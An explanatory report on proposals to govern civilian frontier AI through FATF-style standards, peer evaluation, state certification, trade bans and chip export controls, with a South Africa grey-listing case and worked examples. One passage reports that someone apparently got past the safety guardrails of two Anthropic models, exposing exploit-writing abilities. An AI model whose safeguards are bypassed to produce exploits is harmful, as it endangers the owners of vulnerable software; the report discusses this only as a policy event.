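# Proposals to govern AI through standards, peer review and listing on the model of the Financial Action Task Force

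## What does the FATF do, and why do AI proposals cite it?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, checks how well states meet them, and publishes lists of the states that fall short. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, founded it in 1989. Its standards now apply to more than 200 jurisdictions, although it has no founding convention to define its powers, according to *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a literature review from the anti-corruption research centre U4.

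Since 2023 several authors have proposed a similar system for AI, with common standards for how states regulate their AI developers, international checks on whether states meet them, and consequences for states that do not. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed design. It focuses mainly on frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models, trained on broad data at large scale, whose capabilities could endanger public safety. Most of the pressure on states to meet the FATF's standards comes from outside the FATF, and the comparison is useful only to readers who know the source of that pressure.

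### Standards, evaluation and listing

The FATF's standards are 40 Recommendations. Under them, states should, among other things, make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers, freeze terrorists' assets, and ensure that authorities can find out who really owns a company (its "beneficial owner"). The Plenary, a meeting of all members three times a year, adopts and amends the Recommendations by consensus, so every member has a veto in practice. Revision can still be quick. In February 2025, after a public consultation that drew more than 140 responses, the FATF rewrote Recommendation 1 so that countries must allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. No parliament had to ratify the new text.

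The next step is mutual evaluation, in which assessors, mostly from other states, review one state's system. A complete evaluation takes up to 18 months, according to the FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. The FATF's President appoints the team from a pool of trained national experts, and the state under review has no say in the choice. The assessors spend about four months on the state's laws and regulations, and rate its technical compliance on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. Technical compliance means having the laws, powers and procedures that each Recommendation requires. The assessors then visit the country to rate effectiveness, meaning whether those laws and powers produce the intended results. They rate 11 "immediate outcomes" from low to high, one of which is that the authorities investigate terrorist financing and prosecute the people behind it.

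The FATF used to focus mainly on technical compliance, meaning whether a state had the required laws. It shifted towards effectiveness because experience had shown that a state can have those laws and do little to enforce them. The FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* places the burden of proof on the state, so a government that cannot document its inspections and prosecutions will score badly even if no launderer is known to have exploited the gap.

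The assessors hear the state's objections but decide the draft ratings themselves. The FATF Plenary can overrule them only by consensus, and the assessed state has no vote. A single unconvinced member can therefore keep a low rating in place, however many other members support the state.

Bad ratings can lead to a listing. The FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives four numerical thresholds, any one of which sends a state to a review group. A state can also be sent there if a member nominates it over a specific ris, or if it refuses to allow its evaluation to be published on time. After a poor evaluation, the state has a year to fix the problems. If it has not done enough by then, the FATF agrees an action plan with it, requires a commitment from its political leaders, and may put it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. For high-risk states on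 the "black list", the FATF calls on other countries to apply enhanced due diligence (closer checks on customers and transactions) and, in the worst cases, countermeasures.

After the October 2026 Plenary, the black list held only three countries: Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports. The FATF called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. The FATF's *grey list* (2026) had 22 entries in June and fell to 18 in October, when four countries left and none joined.

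Which countries appear on the lists depends on more than their ratings. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to prioritize reviewing its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above USD 10 billion. Least developed countries are no longer actively reviewed unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk. The FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the new round of evaluations (FATF, 2024). The round runs on a six-year cycle, and states have three years after an evaluation to fix the problems assessors found (FATF, 2022).

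### Who imposes the penalty

The FATF's language about grey-listed states is mild. In *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025), the FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence on them, and it warns against cutting off entire classes of customers. It asks only that members take the listing into account when they analyse risk. Yet the FATF also openly relies on publicity to put pressure on states that want to keep their position in the global economy, and it depends on others to supply that pressure.

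Being listed by the FATF affects a country more in some markets than in others, because governments respond to the listing differently. The FATF grey-listed Monaco in June 2024. A year later the European Union added Monaco to its own list of high-risk jurisdictions. EU law then required banks to apply stricter checks to any financial activity linked to Monaco, causing delays, extra paperwork and sometimes blocked deals (Brussels Signal, 2025). The UK also draws on both FATF lists for its own rules (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025). In the United States, according to National Law Review, grey-listing does not by itself oblige a bank to apply enhanced due diligence to every customer with a connection to the country, but the bank weighs the listing in its own risk assessment.

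Once a country is listed, banks and investors add to the pressure on it to comply. Extra checks cost money, and an investor may prefer to put the funds somewhere simpler. U4 cites research finding that damage to a state's reputation among investors pushes it to comply, because capital has left or the government fears it will. It also cites a finding that the loss of foreign investment weighs more heavily on smaller economies. However, the weaknesses that put a country on the list might have deterred investors even without the listing. Fear of listing also pushes states to comply even when no listing follows, and the FATF relies on this fear to make states act quickly during their year of grace.

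### South Africa on the grey list

South Africa, itself a member of the FATF, shows the whole sequence. Staff of the International Monetary Fund led the evaluation jointly with the regional body for eastern and southern Africa, and visited the country in November 2019. The FATF adopted the report in June 2021 and published it that October. The report, *South Africa's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2021), describes a solid legal framework, poor implementation and a failure to pursue serious cases, including "State Capture", the corrupt influence of businesses and politicians over the country's decision-making.

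Set against the thresholds for referral, the ratings come out as follows.

| Threshold (any one is enough) | South Africa's result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 of the 40 Recommendations partially compliant or non-compliant | 20 (15 partially compliant, 5 non-compliant) | Yes |
| The same poor ratings on at least 3 of Recommendations 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20 | 3 (Recommendations 5, 6 and 10) | Yes |
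| Low or moderate effectiveness on at least 9 of the 11 outcomes, with at least 2 low | 11 (8 moderate, 3 low) | Yes |
| Low effectiveness on at least 6 outcomes | 3 | No |

South Africa exactly met the first two thresholds. A better rating on Recommendation 5, the terrorist-financing offence, would have put it below both, but it would still have met the threshold in the third row because none of the 11 outcomes was rated "substantial" or higher.

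The South African government then began work on 67 recommended actions. Its representatives met the reviewers in Morocco in January 2023. The FATF acknowledged significant progress but still grey-listed the country on 24 February 2023, as the South African Government's *Listing of South Africa by the Financial Action Task Force* (2023) records. While South Africa worked through the 22 items in its action plan, the FATF also re-rated its laws under the ordinary follow-up process. The FATF's *South Africa's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024), for example, records an upgrade from partially to largely compliant on Recommendation 2, which covers national coordination.

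To get off the list, South Africa had to enforce its laws as well as improve them. Reviewers returned at the end of July 2025 to confirm that the reforms would last, and the FATF removed the country on 24 October 2025, after 32 months. The reforms that the FATF credited were mostly in enforcement: more investigations of serious and complex money laundering, more police requests for financial intelligence, and sanctions on companies that hide their owners. National Treasury's *Treasury on South Africa South Africa exiting FATF greylist* (2025) thanks the EU, the UK, the United States, Switzerland and the World Bank for technical assistance. It also warns that the next mutual evaluation, due to run from the first half of 2026 to October 2027, could put the country back on the list.

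Almost six years passed between the assessors' first visit and removal from the list. That may be tolerable for bank supervision, but it is a difficulty for proposals to use the same method for AI, which changes every few months.

### What AI authors take from the model

AI proposals cite the FATF partly because it works without a treaty. Such a body can begin as soon as a few governments agree to it, and the FATF has lasted for decades. Trager and colleagues want a global summit to set the milestones for an AI regime, but they also suggest that a smaller group of states could start in parallel and expand later. They argue that a small group may be the only route to an early agreement, and that its existence may push a wider group to reach agreement.

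The FATF also reviews states and leaves the banks to national supervisors. In AI, international inspectors inside the leading laboratories would see designs that companies and governments want to keep secret, and states might try to use an inspectorate to get at them. That risk is smaller if domestic regulators deal with the firms and the international body deals only with the regulators, but some risk remains because somebody still has to check the regulators' work. This arrangement is called jurisdictional certification. An international body certifies that a state's regulatory system, rather than a firm or a product, meets a common standard. In the proposal by Trager and colleagues, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would issue the certificates.

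AI proposals also cite the FATF because it exerts pressure through markets. AI companies sell across borders and depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The supply chain for specialised AI chips is highly concentrated, so a few states could withhold chips that others need. This would limit training more than use, because running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its trained parameters.

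Trager and colleagues want states to ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and suggest export controls on chips as a further step. Such conditional market access is much harsher than anything that follows automatically from the FATF's grey list. The other two bodies they borrow from, both UN agencies, offer a closer precedent.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for civil aviation. Its auditors examine whether a state has the laws, qualified inspectors and licensing procedures to hold its airlines to those standards. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does much the same for shipping, and its audits have been compulsory for member states since 2016. Both organizations audit governments' oversight and do not certify individual airlines or ships.

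Neither agency can close a market, but a national regulator can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign aviation authorities against ICAO's standards and sorts them into two categories. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones. In May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2, and Mexican airlines could no longer open new US routes, even if their own planes and crews had no faults. The FAA restored the higher rating in September 2023, after the Mexican authority had corrected its failings. The AI proposal needs a similar combination of an international standard, a judgement about a government and a denial of access. The difference is that the FAA makes the judgement itself and enforces it at the US border, without needing other states to join in.

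The AI proposals differ on whether a state meets the standard by passing a set of laws or by showing results. They also differ on who evaluates the state, whether those evaluators can see enough of what its regulators and developers do, and what happens to a state that fails.

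## How would an International AI Organization certify states?

Ho and colleagues (2023) sketched a similar body in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published a month before the IAIO design. Their "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would set safety standards, help states adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. It was one of four institutions they thought the world might need, alongside a scientific commission, a partnership to spread access to AI and a joint project for safety research. Lewis Ho later co-wrote the IAIO proposal.

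Ho and colleagues compared forms of monitoring by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The FATF, ICAO and IMO examine a state's regulations, and in some cases whether the state enforces them. The most intrusive option would send international inspectors into large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive, and did not commit to any of these forms. Trager and colleagues proposed examining states' regulations and enforcement, and worked out what a state would have to do to pass.

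### The assumption about licensing

An international body can certify a state's oversight of AI only if that oversight exists. In 2023 Trager and colleagues presumed that regulators in the leading AI states had begun to set it up. They thought it likely that those states would soon combine liability for harm with licensing or something close to it. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission to build or release certain models. The leading regulators would then help other countries set up matching agencies and harmonize the rules, and the International AI Organization would be established after that.

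That expectation can be checked against *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the IAIO proposal, co-led the programme behind it. The study assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds had "relatively stable arrangements" for setting and updating standards, but only five had them for controlling how AI is deployed. Those five may not all license frontier models, because the indicator covers approval, licensing or filing as well as other matters, such as legal arrangements for suspending a model.

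For the leading states, the World Internet Conference describes US memoranda on the responsibilities of federal agencies and a British institute that evaluates frontier models, but neither is a licensing system. An IAIO founded now would probably have to ask most of its founding states to pass new laws before it could certify them.

The regime would also cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues chose this scope partly because private firms were building most of the leading models. In 2022, US firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with roughly $3 billion from the US government. Another reason was that every leading AI state was already discussing civilian regulation, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. They also expected civilian rules to help with military AI later, since armed forces rely on civilian technology and governments could test monitoring techniques on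 civilian firms first.

However, the definition exempts any AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A government could therefore remove a project from the regime by taking it over.

### The three licences

The IAIO's standards would specify what governments should demand from the companies on their territory. Trager and colleagues sketch one version, in which each state must require licences for frontier models, the firms that train them and the data centres used for the training. The compute threshold for models is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

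| What needs a licence | Example threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and deploying a frontier model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer describes the training method, data and hardware in advance; the developer or a third party evaluates the risks; the regulator controls access to the deployed model and requires security measures |
| An AI firm | Training above a certain amount of compute (no figure given) | The firm shows that its systems are secure, follows guidance on sharing models and documents its past compliance |
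| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre-quality chips | The operator accounts for every such chip it buys, protects models from theft, turns away unlicensed firms and projects, and reports frontier training and high-risk uses |

Each licence supports the others. A firm without a licence could not rent a large data centre, because the operator would risk its own licence by renting to it. A licensed firm would still need permission for each new frontier model, and regulators could check by technical means that it used the hardware it had named. Trager and colleagues also wanted new liability rules. In the United States, for example, people harmed by AI may struggle even to establish that they have a right to sue.

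Both figures in the table are only examples, and the compute threshold would have to change as algorithms improve. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a centre with 1,000 chips reaches 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. A centre with 500 chips would fall below the licensing threshold for data centres, yet it could train the same model in about 58 days. The developer would still need a licence, but the data centre would not have to ask to see it or report the training.

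A developer could also split one training run between several small centres. Trager and colleagues noticed this problem and suggested that regulators consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are. They also suggested that a centre's total computing speed might be a better measure than its number of chips. The reporting duty would also help to expose a split run, but it would bind only the centres large enough to need a licence.

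### What the IAIO would check

The IAIO would assess whether a state had written the standards into its law and could reliably enforce them, following the FATF's distinction between technical compliance and effectiveness. Trager and colleagues expect the assessment to test whether a state achieved a defined set of outcomes, modeled on the FATF's 11 immediate outcomes. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, gives lax rules and weak enforcement as examples of why a state might fail.

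The proposal does not specify the outcomes that assessors would look for, and this part of the FATF model is hard to carry over to AI. Banks in almost every country handle suspicious transactions, so a financial regulator has reports, investigations and prosecutions to show an assessor. An AI regulator in a small country might go for years without receiving an application to train a frontier model. With no results to examine, assessors would have to judge whether the regulator was ready to act, which is closer to assessing its staff and legal powers.

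ICAO's audits are closer to that kind of assessment. According to Trager and colleagues, ICAO can demand information from states and publishes each state's level of compliance. When auditors doubt that a state can properly oversee its airlines or airports, they can record a "Significant Safety Concern".

ICAO also helps states fix the problems its audits find, and the IAIO would do the same. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people on site, while France, the UK and Singapore provided free courses.

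The International Maritime Organization audits states but has no enforcement powers. Port authorities use the information from its audits and can detain or turn away ships from a state that fails. A certificate from an International AI Organization would likewise have force only if states wrote it into their trade laws.

States that could not afford their own technical agency could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms. IAIO staff would do the technical checks, and the state would impose any penalties. This would save the state the cost of building an agency, keeping it up to date and protecting the data it collects. It might also speed up the state's entry into the market and reassure other governments that the checks were fair. Trager and colleagues recall a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, that a lift inspected by the building's owner would inspire less confidence than one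 inspected by an outside company.

Using this service would not be enough for a state to be certified, because the state would still have to act promptly on what the monitors found. But the service does create a conflict of interest, because in certifying such a state the IAIO would be judging a system that depended partly on its own work. The proposal gives certification and the monitoring of firms to different parts of the organization, which should reduce the conflict but would not remove it.

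A leading AI state could also run its own assessments alongside the IAIO's, as the FAA does in aviation. It might do so if it had information about the technology that was relevant to the standards but that it was unwilling to share with an international body. It could go further and refuse to trade with states that didn't let outside monitors examine their firms. Trager and colleagues expected this to be controversial, since the leading state would in effect be applying its laws abroad. It might also weaken the IAIO, because states would have less reason to seek a certificate that no longer guaranteed them access.

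### One state's route to a certificate

Kelland, an invented country of 20 million people, has one AI developer and two data centres, one with 3,000 chips and the other with 800. The developer wants to train a model using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kelland wants a certificate so that its companies can keep selling abroad.

Kelland's government starts by drafting a law that sets out the three licences. Under the example thresholds, the developer's planned model and the larger data centre need licences, but the smaller centre does not. The developer itself also needs a licence if its training compute exceeds the threshold for firms. The law gives a new regulator powers to demand records, impose fines and withdraw licences. Kelland may also have to restrict trade with uncertified states, since Trager and colleagues suggest making this a condition of certification. It does not have to ratify a treaty first.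 Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, counts this among the design's advantages.

Kelland can afford only a small regulator, so it asks the IAIO to do the technical monitoring. The monitors compare the larger data centre's purchase records with the chips in the building and find that 200 chips are missing. Kelland's regulator orders the operator to explain, learns that the operator lent the chips to an unlicensed firm, and fines the operator. The fine gives Kelland evidence that it enforces its law.

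Kelland then gives the IAIO the information about its regulatory system. The assessors read the law and find that a minister can exempt any company of "national importance" from the licensing rules. Kelland repeals the exemption. The assessors then examine how the regulator handled the missing chips and reviewed the developer's plans. If they are satisfied, the IAIO certifies Kelland.

The IAIO could check part of this against its own records. Trager and colleagues suggest that it might track where AI chips are and who owns them, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. This would make it easier to catch a state that overlooked a large data centre.

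The certificate covers Kelland's regulatory system, not the developer's model. Kelland's regulator still has to decide whether the developer may release the model. If the IAIO tightens its standards, Kelland must change its rules to stay certified.

Trager and colleagues do not specify a rating scale, pass mark, timetable or right of appeal, and they do not say whether a state with good laws but an untested regulator could receive a provisional certificate. The FATF has worked out many of these details for its own reviews, and an IAIO could copy some of them, although most states never have to ask for approval under the FATF's system.

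### Listing and certifying

In a footnote, Trager and colleagues describe the grey and black lists as the FATF's version of certification. But the FATF lists only exceptions, which is an important difference. After the October 2026 Plenary, only 21 of the 200 or more jurisdictions in its network were on either list, and the rest did not have to apply for anything to stay off. Nothing changed for other jurisdictions when the FATF grey-listed Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February 2026, or when it removed Algeria and Namibia in June.

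Under the IAIO, every state would be uncertified until the organization approved it. A state that had done nothing wrong would be treated the same as one that had failed, at least until the assessors assessed it.

Certifying every state could take a long time. At the pace of the FATF's six-year cycle, an IAIO would have to assess about 33 jurisdictions a year to get through 200, and the last states in the queue would face trade restrictions for the whole six years. The queue would be shorter at first if only a few states took part, but the restrictions are meant to persuade more states to join, which would lengthen it.

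The FATF can also leave a country alone, as it now usually does with the least developed countries, which spares them the harm of being listed. The IAIO could not help them this way, because a country it ignored would remain uncertified. Monitoring firms on a state's behalf would reduce the cost of certification but not the wait. A simpler procedure for countries with no large data centres might shorten the wait, but Trager and colleagues do not propose one.

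Delays also cause different errors in the two systems. More than three years passed between the assessors' visit to South Africa and its grey-listing, during which other countries' banks had no FATF listing to warn them about South Africa's weak enforcement. A slow IAIO would instead shut out well-regulated states. That may be the better error if the country is training frontier models and a single unsafe release could cause harm across borders, but it is much harder to justify for a country whose companies only use models built elsewhere.

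A government could also hurt a rival more easily under certification than under listing. It would only have to block the rival's approval, rather than get the rival listed, and if the IAIO decided by consensus, one member could block approval alone.

Neither ICAO nor the IMO offers a close precedent for certifying states. Ho and colleagues describe countries banning flights from places without "ICAO-certification", but ICAO only audits states, and national regulators impose the bans. The certificate therefore has the least precedent of any part of the IAIO design.

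### Why certify states and not firms?

An international body could certify AI developers directly. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsible forestry, uses such a system. More than 40 organizations audit forestry firms and their projects against its standards, and another body audits the auditors. Firms take part because certified wood can sell for a higher price.

Trager and colleagues preferred certifying states chiefly because it keeps the leading firms' designs away from international inspectors. Domestic regulators can also respond quickly when a firm breaks the rules, because they have legal powers over it. States also keep some freedom in how they meet the standards, which matters when, for example, the EU and the United States disagree about privacy.

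A higher market price for certified timber may be enough to attract responsible firms, but a reckless AI developer could do without the label. A licensing law would apply to that developer whether or not it wanted a certificate.

The main drawback of certifying states is that other countries have to trust a government to regulate its own companies, even though it may have invested in them or be counting on them to beat foreign rivals. An auditor who certifies a firm at least examines the product. With an IAIO certificate, a foreign buyer would know that a competent regulator had been in charge, but not what it had found.

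International inspection would avoid some of this dependence on national regulators. OpenAI's leaders had proposed something like an IAEA for AI in May 2023, a few months before the IAIO design appeared. Trager and colleagues thought an agency covering both civilian and military AI was desirable, but expected it to take a long time and did not want civilian regulation to wait for it.

They also doubted that the nuclear model would work well for AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to examine the countries with the most advanced technology, which have the most to hide and the most power to refuse. The nuclear powers also share an interest in stopping other states from acquiring the bomb, whereas the interests of the leading AI states diverge more. When the IAEA finds a violation,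 it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the process is slow and highly political. Domestic regulators could act against a firm much sooner.

Trager and colleagues support their approach by citing the record of existing bodies. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's Recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The aviation figures are impressive, but aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved over those 75 years, and ICAO's audits are only one part of the system. The FATF figure measures only compliance, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much the FATF has reduced money laundering.

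## How would uncertified states lose access to markets, chips and models?

Trager and colleagues leave it to certified states to penalize uncertified ones through their own trade laws, first with import bans and then with export controls. In a stronger version of the scheme, a state would have to adopt both measures to keep its certificate.

### Import bans

A state would ban imports by adopting a safety regulation that lets companies sell certain AI products only if the products' supply chain meets the certification rule. Governments already do something similar in aviation. China, for example, accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if it meets ICAO's standards. Trager and colleagues expect that if most large markets adopted such a rule for AI, any state developing commercial AI would badly want a certificate.

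The proposal words the ban in different ways, so how much trade the ban would stop is unclear. In one place, AI products may enter only if their supply chains involve no uncertified jurisdictions. In another, the test is whether the AI behind the product was trained in a certified jurisdiction. Suppose a firm in an uncertified state builds a translation app on a model trained in a certified state. The first wording would keep the app out and the second would let it in. The second would be much less restrictive for countries waiting for certification, since many of them use foreign models and train none of their own.

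The broadest wording covers any goods whose supply chains contain uncertified AI. It would apply to a washing machine made in a certified state if the manufacturer's programmers used a coding assistant from an uncertified state to write its control software, even though nobody could tell this by examining the machine.

Timber poses the same problem, since responsibly and irresponsibly harvested planks look alike. The Forest Stewardship Council addresses it through "chain-of-custody" certification, in which certified wood passes only between certified companies on its way to market. Trager and colleagues note that this method suits goods that buyers cannot tell apart, which can include digital assets. They point to techniques for marking who owns a file and showing that nobody has tampered with it, and to emerging standards for recording where digital content came from.

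Those techniques would mostly help honest suppliers. A signed record can show that a file came from a particular tool, but a file without one may still have been made with AI. A programmer can copy code from an assistant, edit it and discard the record. A model's origin can also be unclear. A company in a certified state could download an open-weight model from an uncertified state, train it further and sell the result under its own name. The proposal gives no rule for deciding where such a model comes from, and sets no threshold below which a product containing uncertified AI may pass.

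Customs officials would have to rely on manufacturers' declarations, backed by audits and fines. That might work for direct sales of models and AI services, because a regulator can ask the seller who trained the model and where. It might also work for cars and medical devices, which regulators already check before sale. For most other goods, officials would mainly catch firms that admitted to breaking the ban. Trager and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, writing that software is harder to control than physical products and that export-control frameworks would have to adapt.

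### Export controls on chips and models

Certified states could also refuse to export AI inputs, models and products to uncertified states. Trager and colleagues suggest a multilateral regime like the existing ones for missile technology, nuclear materials, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms. Members of those regimes tell one another which exports look sensitive. Under a "no undercut" policy, a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another. Members also have experience with general-purpose goods such as chemistry equipment, which, like AI chips, have many harmless uses.

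A certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. Governments already withhold chips for other reasons, including geopolitical rivalry, and the proposal would let them continue doing so. A state could therefore pass the IAIO's assessment and still be unable to buy the best chips. For a government that expects a refusal anyway, the export controls offer little reason to seek a certificate.

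Chips are much easier to trace than code. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *United States Announces Export Controls* explains that the rule also stopped foreign manufacturers from passing on US technology. All high-end chips had some connection to the United States, so one government could restrict sales by factories in other countries. The IAIO's members would try to do the same jointly, supplying chips only to certified states.

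Access to models has proved harder to control. A US framework, since rescinded, placed the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. It sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential access, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In 2026 the US government went further by requiring a licence before the AI company Anthropic could export its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Reports suggested that someone had found a way past the models' safety guardrails, exposing their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not restrict access by nationality at short notice, particularly for foreigners working legally in the United States, so it disabled the models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1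 July, with tighter guardrails.

An IAIO ban would depend on customers' location, which companies can screen for more easily than nationality. Some users would still get access through an intermediary in a certified state. Anthropic's experience suggests that companies would need notice before a state lost its certificate. No export rule can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

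### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Under the basic version, states could choose whether to adopt the bans. Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version in which, after some lead time, a state must have both the import and export rules in its own law to be certified.

Making enforcement a condition of certification is meant to deal with free-riding. A government that cuts off trade with an offender loses sales and pays more for imports, while every other country shares the benefit. Each government would therefore prefer that another do it, and international agreements often go unenforced as a result. Under the certification rule, a government that spares the offender risks its own access to certified markets. The bans apply by default, so the job of organizing enough governments shifts to the states that oppose enforcement, which have to get the international rules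 changed.

The FATF has a milder rule of this kind. Under its Recommendation 19, states should require their banks to apply enhanced due diligence to high-risk countries when the FATF calls for it, so a state's own rating depends partly on its readiness to act against others. Trager and colleagues cite parts of the IMO's maritime regulation as a case where putting enforcement into domestic law has worked well. They also cite research finding that treaties are most likely to achieve their aims when they include enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance. That finding may overstate how well trade penalties work, since governments may accept them mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

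The argument is convincing for small and medium-sized members but weaker when a very large market stops enforcing. The IAIO would then have to withdraw that member's certificate, and all the others would have to cut off trade with one of their biggest customers. Each would again hope to avoid the loss of trade, and the free-rider problem would return. Trager and colleagues claim only that the condition reverses the usual logic "to some extent".

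They also concede that the stronger version would be harder to launch, although political leaders could at least present it at home as a serious attempt to solve the problem. Once it was running, the departure of a key state might set off a series of changes that caused the agreement to shrink back to its weaker version or collapse. They think only a few markets would be large enough to cause this.

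### When would a state join?

An example with invented figures shows how such a cascade could happen. AI trade with foreign markets is worth 10 units a year to Kelland, the imaginary country from the licensing example, and complying with the IAIO's standards costs it 3. Without a certificate, Kelland loses only its AI trade with certified markets. It should therefore join once those markets account for more than 30% of the value of its foreign AI trade.

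| Certified markets' share of Kelland's AI trade | Yearly loss if uncertified | Yearly cost of complying | Kelland's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 3 | Stay out |
| 45%, after more states join | 4.5 | 3 | Join |
| 25%, after a large member leaves | 2.5 | 3 | Leave |

When members' share of Kelland's AI trade rises from 25% to 45%, Kelland joins and is 1.5 units a year better off than it would be outside. Then a member that accounts for 20% of Kelland's AI trade leaves the scheme. The certificate now protects only 2.5 units of trade but still costs 3, so Kelland leaves too.

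Kelland's departure makes the certificate less valuable to everyone else. A neighbour with the same amount of AI trade but compliance costs of 2.4 would have stayed in with the certified share at 25%. If Kelland's exit cuts that share to 22% for the neighbour, it leaves too.

The example so far leaves out what Kelland would lose by enforcing the bans itself. Under the stronger version, Kelland would have to cut its own AI trade with uncertified markets, in the worst case entirely. In that case, with the certified share at 45%, Kelland would keep 4.5 units of trade if it joined, or 1.5 after paying the 3-unit cost of joining, compared with 5.5 if it stayed out.

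If s is the certified share, Kelland now joins only when 10s − 3 is greater than 10(1 − s), which means s must be above 65%. If Kelland lost only half of its trade with uncertified markets through enforcement, the threshold would be about 53%. Both thresholds are far above the original 30%.

The enforcement condition therefore makes a small scheme less attractive to join, but it also makes the threat to outsiders credible. Suppose that certified markets made up 80% of Kelland's AI trade, but enforcement was optional and the markets that imposed the ban made up only 25%. Kelland would lose 2.5 units by staying out and would not comply. If all the certified markets had to impose the ban, Kelland would have 2 units if it stayed out and 5 if it joined, even after losing all its trade with uncertified markets.

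This complicates Trager and colleagues' idea of starting with a small group of states. The group could begin with optional enforcement and make it compulsory once most large markets had joined. The proposal's lead time would allow this, but members would not know in advance whether enforcement would ever become compulsory.

The result would also change if the ban stopped only part of the forbidden trade. If it stopped 60%, with the certified share at 45% and no enforcement costs, an uncertified Kelland would lose 2.7 units, less than the cost of complying. But much of the compliance cost might go on setting up a regulator. If running it cost only 2 units a year, Kelland would stay in the scheme after the large member left.

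Trade share also does not measure a country's need for chips. Kelland might trade very little with the states that make chips and still be unable to train a model without their chips. The example leaves out retaliation, sales that exporters could redirect to other markets, and the value Kelland places on safer AI. A government might accept a trade loss in return for safer AI, which would lower the thresholds.

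### Would the bans be legal?

States that lost trade could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids members from favouring one country's goods over another's (Article I) and restricts bans and quotas on imports and exports (Article XI). A rule that admits products from certified states and excludes the same products from uncertified states would probably need an exception.

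Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that such exceptions exist. They concede that trade law's coverage of AI is debatable, but assume for the sake of argument that it does apply. Article XX of the GATT lets states take measures necessary to protect life or health, provided the measures are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Article XXI lets them protect their "essential security interests". The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which would matter for models that customers use online, contains matching exceptions in Articles XIV and XIV bis.

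They also rely on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which allows product rules for purposes such as safety and national security. The agreement encourages states to base those rules on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

The bans might still have to pass a "necessity test". A WTO panel would weigh the importance of the interest at stake, how much the bans help to protect it, and how severely they restrict trade. It would then ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass as long as they effectively reduced the risks from AI.

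That condition is hard to meet, because an excluded country would propose less restrictive alternatives, such as having the importing state test the foreign model itself or approve the firm that built it. The IAIO's defenders could reply that tests of a finished model may miss dangers that a regulator would have caught during training. They would find it harder to defend a ban on a well-regulated state that was only waiting for its assessment, because the ban would then be due to the delay and not to any risk.

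The washing machine would be even harder to exclude. Trager and colleagues say that the exceptions usually concern the final product and only "arguably" extend to how it was made. A machine whose software came from an uncertified assistant may be identical to one whose software did not. An early IAIO's standards might also not count as international. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade treats a body as international only if membership is open to at least all WTO members, and a small founding group that admitted others by invitation might not qualify.

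Legal scholars have mostly debated the security exception as it applies to US chip policy, not AI certification. The exception, Article XXI, refers to specific security concerns: nuclear materials, trade that supplies armed forces, war or another emergency in international relations, and duties under the UN Charter. Russia and the United States have both claimed that it is "self-judging", meaning that no WTO panel may review a state's decision to use it, as *The Battle for Semiconductor Supremacy* describes. On that view, the bans would survive a WTO challenge whenever the government imposing them said its security was at stake.

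Kim (2025), writing about the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip production in the US, finds that WTO panels take a narrower view and confine the exception to war or a complete severance of diplomatic, trade and political relations. An IAIO member could hardly claim either against a country it had normal relations with just because that country's AI regulator was weak.

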